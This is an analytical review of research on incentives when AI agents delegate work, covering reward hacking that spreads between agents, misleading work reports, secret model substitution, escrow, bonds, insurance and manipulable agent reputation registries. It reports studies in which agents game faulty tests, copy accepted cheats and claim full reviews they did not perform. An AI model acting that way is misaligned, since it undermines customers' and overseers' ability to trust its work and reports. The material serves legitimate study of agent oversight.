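*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how cheating passes between agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, where each agent is one session in which a model submitted work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

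Each agent got a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. Agents cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether it had been accepted. The label was usually automatic and marked any code that passed the visible tests as accepted.

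| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI agent | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little, but an accepted cheat has a very large effect. Rejection helped much less than we might expect. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

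Agents also started cheating without an example to copy. In teams that started with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams with an empty record and were not given it.

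The quality and timing of the check therefore matter for the wholesaler's job. At Vaid's rates, two subcontractors working separately would both cheat in about one job in 200 (0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5 percent). If one could see the other's accepted work before starting, both would cheat in about one job in 15 (0.07 × 0.94 = 6.6 percent). Their failures would then tend to come together, like loan defaults in a recession. A delegating agent that runs only the visible tests could make this worse by accepting a cheat that the other subcontractor then copies. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record may also help, but the experiments didn't test this.

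The choice of subcontractor also matters. An accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain the gap. But another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

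These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary software job would produce, because no honest solution could pass every test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit also didn't always last. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. The rate fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

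Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behaviour seems to have spread between agents through a message board in a real incident. However, the agents that found the board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already, so it is uncertain how much they influenced one another.

### How often delegating agents check

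Few studies directly measure how often delegating agents verify their subcontractors' work. Anthropic gave no rate for the unverified claims that Opus 5 passed on. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) counts verification steps in four records of agent teams and finds none in a team with five subagents, but four records are too few to give a rate. The software that coordinates agents doesn't replace this verification. As *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) explains, it confirms that an agent followed the procedure and declared itself finished, which doesn't show that the output is correct.

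Hiring a separate checker may not solve the problem. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which the coordinating agent asked one subagent to annotate some old code and another to verify the result. The verifier ran the untrusted code and presented this as a stronger check. Running it was unnecessary and could have been dangerous, though the code happened to be harmless. The coordinating agent repeated the verifier's claim, although the record contradicted it.

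Better evidence comes from comparing what agents report with what they do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent and any subagents it used left at least one file unopened. The final report was misleading in 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs, because it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Nobody had told the agents to conceal anything. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the planted faults, while agents that opened every file missed 32 percent.

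Smyth and colleagues then ran 1,200 more reviews with six of the models, requiring subagents in half of them and forbidding them in the other half. Agents that had to delegate more often opened every file. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the report did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, reports on incomplete reviews were more often misleading when the agent had delegated. The delegating agent could have found many of these gaps by asking each subagent which files it had opened and comparing the answers with the full list. This check takes very little effort, so a high m can hardly explain why so many reports were wrong.

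A possible explanation is that training rewards reports that look complete. If a grader can't see what the agent did, it may give an honest report of partial work a lower score than a false claim of success. The grader is like a loan buyer who can't see whether the lender monitors the borrower, except that the grader's mistakes shape how the model behaves in later jobs. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They chose large collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates shouldn't be applied to every job.

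False reports are nevertheless common in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 percent). In a separate set of cases, where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's working time. These figures exclude the user's own time and any harm from false claims that nobody noticed.

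## Whether an AI agent can hold a stake in subcontracted work

The software company in the earlier example gains from the $9 check only if a faulty ordering system would cost it at least $180, which is 30 percent of the wholesaler's $600 loss. A bank gets a stake like this by keeping part of the loan. The software company can't keep part of an ordering system, so its stake has to be money that someone, such as the agent, its operator or an insurer, loses if the system fails.

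### What the agent itself could lose

An AI agent can control money, for instance by holding the keys to a digital wallet and paying other agents from it. But the lawyer Hoppe points out in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026) that moving money doesn't make an agent legally responsible for what it does. Adrian McCullagh reviews the law of agency in Britain, Australia and the United States in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), and concludes that AI systems can't own property or bear responsibility because the law doesn't recognise them as persons. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English legal experts, started from the same premise in its July 2026 statement on AI harms, according to the law firm Freshfields. The money in an agent's wallet therefore belongs to somebody else, usually the operator.

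An agent can't easily get round this by forming a company. Under existing American rules a corporation needs legal persons to oversee its management, although *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that an AI might in theory create a limited liability company without any. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose changing the law to allow an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI agents that could hold property, make contracts and pay damages. They argue that the agents running it would take care not to lose its assets in a lawsuit, because agents need money and computing power for almost any goal.

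Some agents may have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines one that earns enough to pay for its own servers, and compares it to a ship with a distant owner. A court can arrest the ship and hear a claim against it, and the law could treat the agent's assets the same way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes instead to exclude such agents. They couldn't register, and an agent that lost its owner would lose its authority to act once its credentials expired. For now, a customer who wants someone to bear the loss has to turn to the operator.

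### An operator with little money

The operator can owe damages, but it can't pay more than it has. Suppose the contract makes the software company liable for the wholesaler's whole $600 loss, and the company has only $100. Checking lowers its expected payment by 0.05 × $100 = $5, but the check costs $9, so the company skips it.

The same money has to cover all of the company's jobs. Suppose it has $1,000, runs a hundred jobs like this one and owes $180 for each faulty system. With unlimited funds, it would break even by checking. But it can pay in full for only five faults, and it should expect about ten if it never checks. Skipping every check saves $900 and raises the damages it pays by only about $200 on average, if the faults are independent. If a single defect in the underlying model would break all hundred systems, checking might lower the chance of that from 10 to 5 percent. This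 would save the company an average of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, while the checks would still cost $900.

Claudio Zucca makes both points about proposals such as the A-corp, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split its business among many with very little money in each. Requiring each to hold some minimum capital would then achieve little. Many would also run on the same model, so they would fail together. Zucca compares this to a securitisation, with the model's developer as the originator and the people harmed as holders of the senior piece who can't work out what it is worth. To take enough care, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model can't pay, and the full harm from its defects if nobody can observe its safety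 work. The 5 percent that regulators require in securitisations is far below this, though it serves a different purpose.

English law probably doesn't go as far as Zucca would like. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's finding that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they couldn't foresee. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. For a job like the wholesaler's, Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* suggests that the contract will often settle who pays. The wholesaler's best protection is therefore a contract that makes the software company liable for its subcontractors' work and backs that liability with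 money.

### Payment by result, escrow and bonds

The simplest way to back the contract with money is to pay some of the fee later. The wholesaler could pay $629 at the start and $180 six months later if no fault has appeared. A company that checks has a 95 percent chance of receiving the second payment, so the fee is still worth $800 on average, as before (ignoring the delay). Skipping the check would lower that chance by 5 percentage points and cost the company $9 on average, just enough to make checking worthwhile.

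When a customer pays for each token, the unit of text that a language model processes, the seller gains by secretly using a cheaper model and charging for a better one. Payment by result also avoids this problem, which is why Talgam-Cohen's *Incentivizing Quality AI with Statistical and Adaptive Contracts* proposes paying for performance. But if the wholesaler pays by result, it could invent a fault to avoid paying the $180.

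An escrow account protects both sides, because a third party holds the money until someone has judged the work. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes this for agents' fees. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes a similar standard, ERC-8183, which developers proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain. The client pays into escrow, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client. *The Agent Economy* (2026) would have a program on the blockchain release the money on proof of completion, since a customer can't take an agent to court.

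How well escrow works depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator catches only a fraction d of the faults, the company expects to lose only that fraction of the money when the system is faulty, so the escrow has to hold $180/d. If the evaluator catches one fault in four, the escrow has to hold $720 of the $800 fee, which leaves the company $80 toward the $300 it has to pay its subcontractors. If the evaluator catches less than 22.5 percent of faults, even the whole fee is too little. Escrow also works less well if the evaluator releases the money on delivery, because the company's stake then ends before a hidden fault has had time to appear.

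A bond can be larger than the fee because the operator puts up its own money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds made of computing time, which an agent would forfeit if it broke its contract. *Tempting the Agent* analyses a similar arrangement and notes that a larger stake deters cheating but raises the cost of honest work. In the example, if tying up cash costs the company 5 percent of the amount, a $180 bond costs it $9. The bond and the check together cost $18 and add $30 to the value of the system. If the evaluator catches one fault in four, the bond has to be $720 and costs $36, more than the check is worth. A bond is worthwhile here only if the evaluator catches at least 43 percent of faults.

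### Insurance, and stakes that disappear

Insurance compensates the wholesaler even if the operator has no money. McCullagh thinks his findings support considering compulsory insurance, because the victims of a hacked AI system may otherwise find nobody liable. But insurance can remove the reason to check, as a credit default swap does for a bank. A policy that pays the full $600 costs the insurer $30 on average if the software company checks and $60 if it doesn't. An insurer that could observe the checking would charge $30 more for unchecked work, so the company would spend $9 on checking to avoid it. An insurer that couldn't observe the checking would have to charge every company $60, and none would check.

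The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured party pays itself. With a deductible of $180, the company keeps just enough at stake and the insurer covers the other $420. *Quantifying Trust* combines insurance and a stake for jobs in which an agent handles the customer's money. The customer can buy cover from an underwriter, and the agent's provider has to post collateral before it receives the funds. The provider's reason to be careful comes from the collateral, because the customer's policy costs the provider nothing.

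The share of a loan that a bank keeps certifies the loan only if the share is large enough, buyers can see it, and the bank can't secretly sell or insure it. The table applies the same conditions to the operator's stake.

| Arrangement | Can the customer see the stake? | How the operator could shed it | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by result | Yes, in the contract | Sell the right to the later payment, or insure it | The fee |
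| Escrow | Yes, in the account | Sell the right to the money, or insure it | The fee, and the faults the evaluator misses |
| Bond | Yes, if a third party holds it | Have someone else put up the money and bear the loss | The cost of tying up cash |
| Operator liability | The contract, but often not the assets | Insure it, or recover the loss from a subcontractor | The operator's assets |
| Insurance with a deductible | Only if the operator shows the policy | Insure the deductible elsewhere | The deductible, and the operator's assets |

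None of these arrangements meets every condition by itself. Escrow comes closest for a small job with faults that show up quickly. Even then, the company could sell its right to the $180 to a finance firm that assumes the work is sound. The company would get up to $171 immediately and have no reason left to check the work, like a bank that resells the share of a loan it had kept.

### When the agent secretly chooses its model

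An agent can save money without the customer noticing by checking less, using a cheaper model, or having the model do less work on each answer. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) asked how large a share of the output an agent must receive before it uses the better of two models.

In their model, the customer pays the agent a share α of what its answers are worth. The customer can see how accurate the answers are, but not which model the agent used or its token budget, the number of tokens the model may spend on each answer. Accuracy rises with the budget and then levels off:

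q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k is how quickly it gets there, and x is the number of tokens beyond the first b, which the model needs before it can produce any answer. If each token costs c, the agent adds tokens until one more would cost as much as its share of the extra accuracy is worth. This gives

x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk).

If α is below τ, the agent doesn't start work at all. Otherwise, its profit from a model at the best budget is

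M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)] − cb.

The better model costs more per token, and the agent gets only a fraction α of the value of the accuracy that model adds. When α is small, the cheaper model is therefore usually more profitable. The two models are equally profitable at some threshold value of α, and above it the agent switches to the better model.

Sreenivas and Larson measured M, k and b for several small open models. On competition mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 could reach 50 percent accuracy and the 3-billion-parameter model 82 percent. They set the cost per token at 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.020 for the larger, in units where each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer. The agent should switch to the larger model when its share reaches 36.7 percent. With a share of 20 percent, it would earn about 6.2 from the smaller model and 2.9 from the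 larger, so it would use the smaller and get about 45 percent of the answers right instead of 61 percent. At the threshold, it would earn about 14 with either model, and switching would raise accuracy from about 47 to 70 percent.

The customer in this example does best by paying the full 36.7 percent, which leaves it with about 45. If it settled for the smaller model, it would pay about 14 percent and keep about 37. It would prefer to get the larger model for a 23 percent share, but the agent would then secretly use the smaller one.

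In theory the customer could do better still by giving the agent the whole output in return for an upfront fee. The agent would then bear every cost and get every benefit of its choices, so it would choose the best model and budget, and the customer could charge up to about 62. But the agent would have to pay this fee before it had earned anything. Sreenivas and Larson show that if the agent can't do so, the customer has to offer a share instead. An operator with little money is therefore a problem even when no one sues it.

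They tested the predictions with a bandit algorithm, a program that tries different options and learns to favour those that earn the most. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and earned that share of its accuracy on 16 questions, minus the cost of the tokens. The table shows where it learned to switch in six of the pairings.

| Cheaper and better model | Questions | Predicted threshold | Learned threshold |
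|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Mathematics | 36.7% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | Mathematics | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Mathematics | 25.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | Mathematics | 41.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Mixed subjects | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | Mixed subjects | 30.9% | 28.6% |

The algorithm also behaved as predicted in pairings without a threshold. It always used the cheaper model when the better one wouldn't have been more profitable at any share up to 100 percent, and always used the better one when it was more profitable at every share. A second algorithm, playing the customer, learned to offer a share close to the predicted one.

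These results show that the mathematics fits real accuracy curves, but they don't show what share a real agent would need. For most pairings, Sreenivas and Larson chose the better model's price so that a threshold would exist, and a different price would have moved it. The algorithm's only goal was also the payoff they had programmed, so it was bound to respond to a larger share once it had learned enough.

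In a smaller test, language models made the choices. Three larger models each played 220 rounds with the two Llama models, and each had instructions to maximise profit and a record of its last 20 decisions. All three chose the better Llama model more often as the share rose. Two of them chose it too often when the share was below the threshold, and all three used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

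### Do language models respond to a stake?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested more directly whether a model will give up reward to make a check that mostly benefits someone else. The model could take a sure reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and a further amount k to discover a hazard in another agent's task. Malenfant scripted the other agent so that the team succeeded if the model looked for the hazard and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Looking therefore left the model better off only if α was greater than 0.35 + k, which was 0.45 when k was 0.10.

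Three of the five models tested switched close to this threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when its share was 5 points below the threshold and always looked when it was 5 points above it. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same. Claude Opus 4.8 switched near the threshold too, but it looked in 46 percent of the cases where looking would lose it money. Anthropic's Fable 5 looked in 98 percent of those cases, although it understood the payoffs perfectly, and its explanations sometimes put the other agent's safety first.

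Fable 5's willingness to look without a stake didn't carry over to another version of the game. When both agents were free to choose and looking cost 0.15, it looked only 6 percent of the time, and its teams failed at every cost tested. A customer can't assume that a model that checks without a stake in one setting will do so in another.

Two other studies found no effect from offering a reward. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Promising money for correct answers made no detectable difference. The test wasn't very sensitive, because the models already got every addition right and a limit on the length of their answers left little room for extra work.

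Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a better test of effort. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, to find out which each one preferred. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with the promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since the judges preferred the result 77 percent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to perform well.

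These findings are compatible because the payoff in Malenfant's game and in Sreenivas and Larson's small test was the objective the model had been given, whereas the other two studies promised a reward on top of a task. Telling an agent to check the payment code therefore probably does more than telling it that its operator will lose $180, which may have very little effect. The stake has to influence the operator, which can then change the agent's instructions or use a different model.

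This is also a problem for the A-corp, which relies on agents caring about the company's assets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which language models make choices much as economic theory assumes. But it warns that even if AI agents are optimisers, we can't be sure what they are optimising.

### Why a long chain runs out of stakes

A subcontractor can hire subcontractors of its own, so several companies may stand between the wholesaler and the finished code. Suppose there are four, and the system has a 75 percent chance of working if none of them checks anything. Each can raise that chance by 5 percentage points by spending $9 to check the work it passes on. Every check is worthwhile because it adds $30 to the value of the system.

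If nobody can tell afterwards which company let a fault through, each must stand to lose $180 when the system fails for checking to be worthwhile. Three companies would together bear $540, or 90 percent of the $600 loss. Four would have to bear $720, which is more than the whole loss. If the four split the $600 equally, each would bear $150 and gain only $7.50 from a $9 check, so none would check, and the chance of a working system would be 75 percent instead of 95 percent.

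Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 for teams whose members share their joint output. In Malenfant's summary, a member makes an effort only if its own share of the extra output is worth more than the effort costs, but the team gains whenever the whole extra output is worth more than that cost. The shares add up to one, so they can't all be large.

Penalties greater than the loss would solve this, but someone has to receive the extra $120. If the wholesaler received it, the wholesaler would be better off with a broken system than a working one, and would have a reason to break the system or report a false fault. Holmström proposed that an outsider take the surplus, but the outsider would then profit from failures, so it must have no way to cause them. The companies also need enough money to pay the penalties. The subcontractors in the original job earned $150 each, so withholding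 the whole fee would still not make a $9 check worthwhile.

A better solution is to keep records that show where each fault came from. Each company would then pay $180 only for faults it had let through, and the penalties for one failure would seldom add up to more than the loss. Cheaper checks would also help, because if a check cost $3, each company would need to bear only 10 percent of the loss, and a chain could have ten companies.

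Another solution is to have fewer companies run the agents. If one company ran all four, a single stake of $180 would be enough, because the company would risk the same $180 every time it skipped a check. The limit is therefore on the number of companies, and one company can add agents without using up any more of the loss.

### An agent that its subcontractor has indemnified

An operator can also pass its stake on to its subcontractors. Suppose the software company owes the wholesaler the full $600 if the system is faulty, but its subcontractors have agreed to reimburse whatever it pays. If they are sure to pay, a fault costs the company nothing, so it has no reason to spend $9 on a check. The wholesaler may wrongly expect the company to be careful because it has accepted full liability.

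A partial or doubtful indemnity weakens the company's incentive to check by less than a full and certain one does. If the subcontractors cover a fraction g of the loss and have a probability s of being able to pay, the company gains 0.05 × $600 × (1 − gs) by checking. This covers the $9 cost of checking as long as gs is no more than 0.70. For example, if the subcontractors promise a full indemnity but have a 50% chance of being bankrupt, the company gains $15 by checking, so it still checks.

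The subcontractors now bear the loss, so the stake has moved to them. This can be an improvement if they are better than the delegating agent at finding their own mistakes. But a fault such as charging some orders twice may come from the way the ordering pages and the payment code work together. Each subcontractor sees only its own part, and only the delegating agent can test the whole system. The loss then falls on subcontractors that can't do the check, just as it falls on the seller of a swap who has no rights over the bank's borrower.

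The wholesaler could ask for a contract that requires the software company to bear the first $180 of any loss itself, without insuring it, selling it or recovering it from a subcontractor. The wholesaler would still have to trust the company to comply, because an indemnity is a private agreement between the company and its subcontractors.

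## Whether an AI agent can have a reputation to protect or make good its failures

The software company can arrange for its subcontractors to repay the damages it owes, but they can't easily compensate it for the business it loses when customers stop trusting it. Reputation might therefore keep its agent checking where a contract fails to. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, this works only if the seller keeps the same name from one sale to the next, buyers can see how its past sales turned out, neglecting to monitor makes a bad outcome more likely, and whoever decides whether to monitor cares about later profits.

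The last two conditions hold at least partly for AI agents. Skipping the check raises the wholesaler's chance of a faulty system from 5 to 10 percent, so a fault is some evidence that the check was skipped, although it may take months to appear. Later profits matter to the company but perhaps not to its agent, since the language models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment wrote no better when promised a reward.

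Customers who expect the check will pay $30 more for the ordering system, so a trusted company earns $21 more per job after spending $9 on the check. As with a contractual stake, a fault has to cost the company at least $180 to make checking worthwhile, and here the cost is lost profit on later jobs. If customers forgave a fault after one more job, the company would lose only about $20, so it would skip the check. They have to withhold their trust for about 15 jobs. (Nine jobs at $21 would come to more than $180, but even a company that checks everything delivers a faulty system one time in twenty, so it would have lost some of that profit anyway.)

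### When a new name costs nothing

A company that faces 15 jobs without trust could reopen under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in online communities. In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

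If members treated newcomers as well as established members, the best plan would be to cheat and then return under a new name. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious member or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone. It works better to make newcomers earn good treatment. They cooperate with established members, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time, and this gives members a reason to keep an old name.

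The dues fall on honest newcomers too. If a fraction x of the members leaves each round and new ones replace them, the community loses x/(2 − x) of the possible gains, or about 5 percent when a tenth of the members leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better. Some distrust of strangers is therefore unavoidable when anyone can take a new name for free.

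For the software company, customers could treat every new name like one that has just had a fault, and pay it $30 less for each of its first 15 jobs. This wastes $21 a job, because nobody makes a check that would be worth making. Trusting the newcomer immediately in return for a $180 discount on its first job would be cheaper. The discount only moves money from the company to a customer, and the company then has $180 to lose if it drops its name. Friedman and Resnick likewise found that dues paid to others do less harm than a slow start with small transactions. An honest company would pay the $180 again after each unlucky fault, which costs it $9 a job on average, but it would still be $12 a job better off than if nobody trusted it.

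An entry fee would have the same effect as dues, but a fee large enough to deter a rich member may shut out a poor one. Friedman and Resnick preferred a name that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and certifies one name for each market, using encryption that keeps it from learning which name it has certified. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust anyone who did.

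For AI agents, the rule would have to be one name per operator, since anyone can copy a program. The intermediary would also have to check who owns each operator, because a company that can set up subsidiaries cheaply could otherwise get a name for each one.

### Registries and ratings in 2026

The main public registries for agents, by contrast, let anyone register as often as they like. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for such registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. The standard went live in January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, another stores customers' ratings, and a third is meant to hold the results of independent checks on the agent's work.

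In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. At that point, the third registry was not yet in use on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
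| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score above 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of registered agents at more than 550,000 by October 2026. Most registrations were placeholders, so this number is a poor measure of how many agents are at work.

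The ratings are even less useful, because an agent's owner, who can't rate it directly, can open another account and rate it from there. For the typical agent, one more perfect rating would lift the average above 90. One bad rating can distort the average just as much, because the standard sets no range for scores. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Some users record an agent's revenue in dollars in the field others use for a score out of 5 or 100.

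The figures for coordination are less certain than the rest. Xiong and colleagues treated reviewers as coordinated if their accounts could be traced to the same original source of money, but accounts that a business funds for many honest users might look the same. When an agent also had other ratings, the suspect ones typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study didn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

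The standard's designers didn't intend the raw average rating to measure trust. A draft on Ethereum's website says that fake accounts can inflate ratings and that other services are expected to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, proof of payment with each rating, and a cost for submitting a rating that rises with the rating's influence.

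Payments may be a better source of information than ratings, because faking them can be made expensive. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected records of 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The payments came from about 163,000 buyers between March and August 2026 and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. A count of a provider's customers would be easy to manipulate, since the provider can pay itself from a thousand accounts and lose only the transaction fees.

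Their method instead starts from providers that the buyer already pays. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $5, and another account has paid the same service $2 and a new search service $3. For this buyer, the search service scores $2, the smallest payment in the chain that links them. A fraudster can move any amount between its own accounts and its own search service, but to add $2 to the score it must pay the translation service $2.

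In a test on 813 buyers, the provider that a variant of this method ranked first was the one the buyer used next in 23.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.7 percent when providers were ranked by number of customers. An attacker would have had to spend 20 percent as much as the buyers did to manipulate it, compared with 0.9 percent under the usual method of recommending what similar buyers use. But the test measured which providers buyers chose, not how well those providers did the work. A company that skips its checks would keep a high score until its customers discovered the faults and went elsewhere.

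Zhang and colleagues' system limits the damage that a false reputation can do. Each agent sets a dollar limit on its trust in others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits covers it. If honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to a fraudster's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk with the fraudster at any time, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 more accounts. Approving a payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is too much for a one-cent service but trivial for an $800 job.

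### Whose record it is

Even an honest record helps a customer only if it describes whoever will do the next job. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token. Its owner can sell the token or rewrite the description attached to it, and the ratings stay with the token either way. A customer may therefore see two years of good ratings for an agent that has a new operator, a new model and new subcontractors.

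An operator that plans to leave the market has no later profits to protect, so it might stop checking its last few jobs. Being able to sell its name gives it a reason to keep its record clean until the end. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Steven Tadelis that supports this. They also cite an earlier model of his in which less able sellers buy the names of better ones, which makes a good name less informative.

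A change of model is harder to judge. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent consists of its identity, memory and code, and so survives a change of model. This definition makes sense for an engineer who has to move an agent to another server. But the paper accepts that the model still shapes what the agent does, and a customer wants to know whether the agent will check the next job. Models differ in how reliably they check, so a record earned with one model is little evidence of how reliably the agent will check with another.

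Asking the agent who it is won't settle the matter either. In the experiments in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), agents continued a conversation normally after their standing instructions stopped giving them a name and character. But when asked whom the user was talking to, they tended to name the underlying model, even after 15 exchanges under the old name. The experiments covered only one family of models.

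A reputation could belong to the model, the agent or the operator, and the best choice depends on what the reputation is for. If customers want to learn how able an agent is, the evidence concerns a particular model with particular tools and subcontractors, and it goes out of date when any of these change. If customers want to punish neglect, the reputation should belong to the operator, which saves the $9 by skipping checks and can decide to spend it. If everyone who uses a model shared one reputation, only the model's developer would have much reason to protect it, because an operator that skipped its checks would keep the whole saving while thousands of others shared the damage.

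A good registry would therefore attach the record to the operator and note which model and subcontractors did each job. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) similarly proposes a written specification of an agent's identity that includes its versions, its origins and the rules for changing it.

Noting which subcontractors a software company used matters because good ones can hide a lack of checking. If their code works 95 percent of the time unchecked, the company has the same record as it would with weaker subcontractors whose code works 90 percent of the time before checking and 95 percent after. If the company has been relying on good subcontractors instead of checking, and then switches to the weaker ones because they are cheaper, its fault rate will double from 5 to 10 percent. Customers who can see the switch could ask for evidence of checking before they order again.

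### A thousand jobs at once

A good record attracts work, and a surge of work makes neglect more tempting. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, a bank that lends γ times as much as usual will monitor only if its reputation is worth at least γm/(δΔ). Staff and office space limit how fast a bank can expand, but an operator can start another copy of its agent for every order that arrives.

Suppose the software company normally gets a few orders a week and suddenly gets a thousand. Skipping all the checks would save it $9,000. If the systems all work or all fail together, skipping the checks raises the chance of failure from 5 to 10 percent, so the company's reputation must be worth at least $180,000 to make checking worthwhile. That equals the extra profit from trust on about 8,600 later jobs. A company that expects the surge to pass does not have that much to lose, though it might if it expected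 a thousand orders every week.

Buyers of the bank's loans could at least see how much it was lending and pay less in a boom. The wholesaler usually can't see how many other orders the company has accepted, although a public record of payments would help.

The calculation changes if the systems fail independently, because customers can then tell fairly clearly from the number of faults whether the company did its checks. It should expect about 50 faults in a thousand jobs if it checks them all and about 100 if it checks none. Suppose customers abandon any company with more than 60. A company that checked everything would lose its customers by bad luck about 7 percent of the time, and one that checked nothing would almost certainly lose them. Skipping only some of the checks wouldn't be profitable either. A reputation worth about $10,000 is then enough to keep the company checking, compared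 with $180,000 when the systems fail together.

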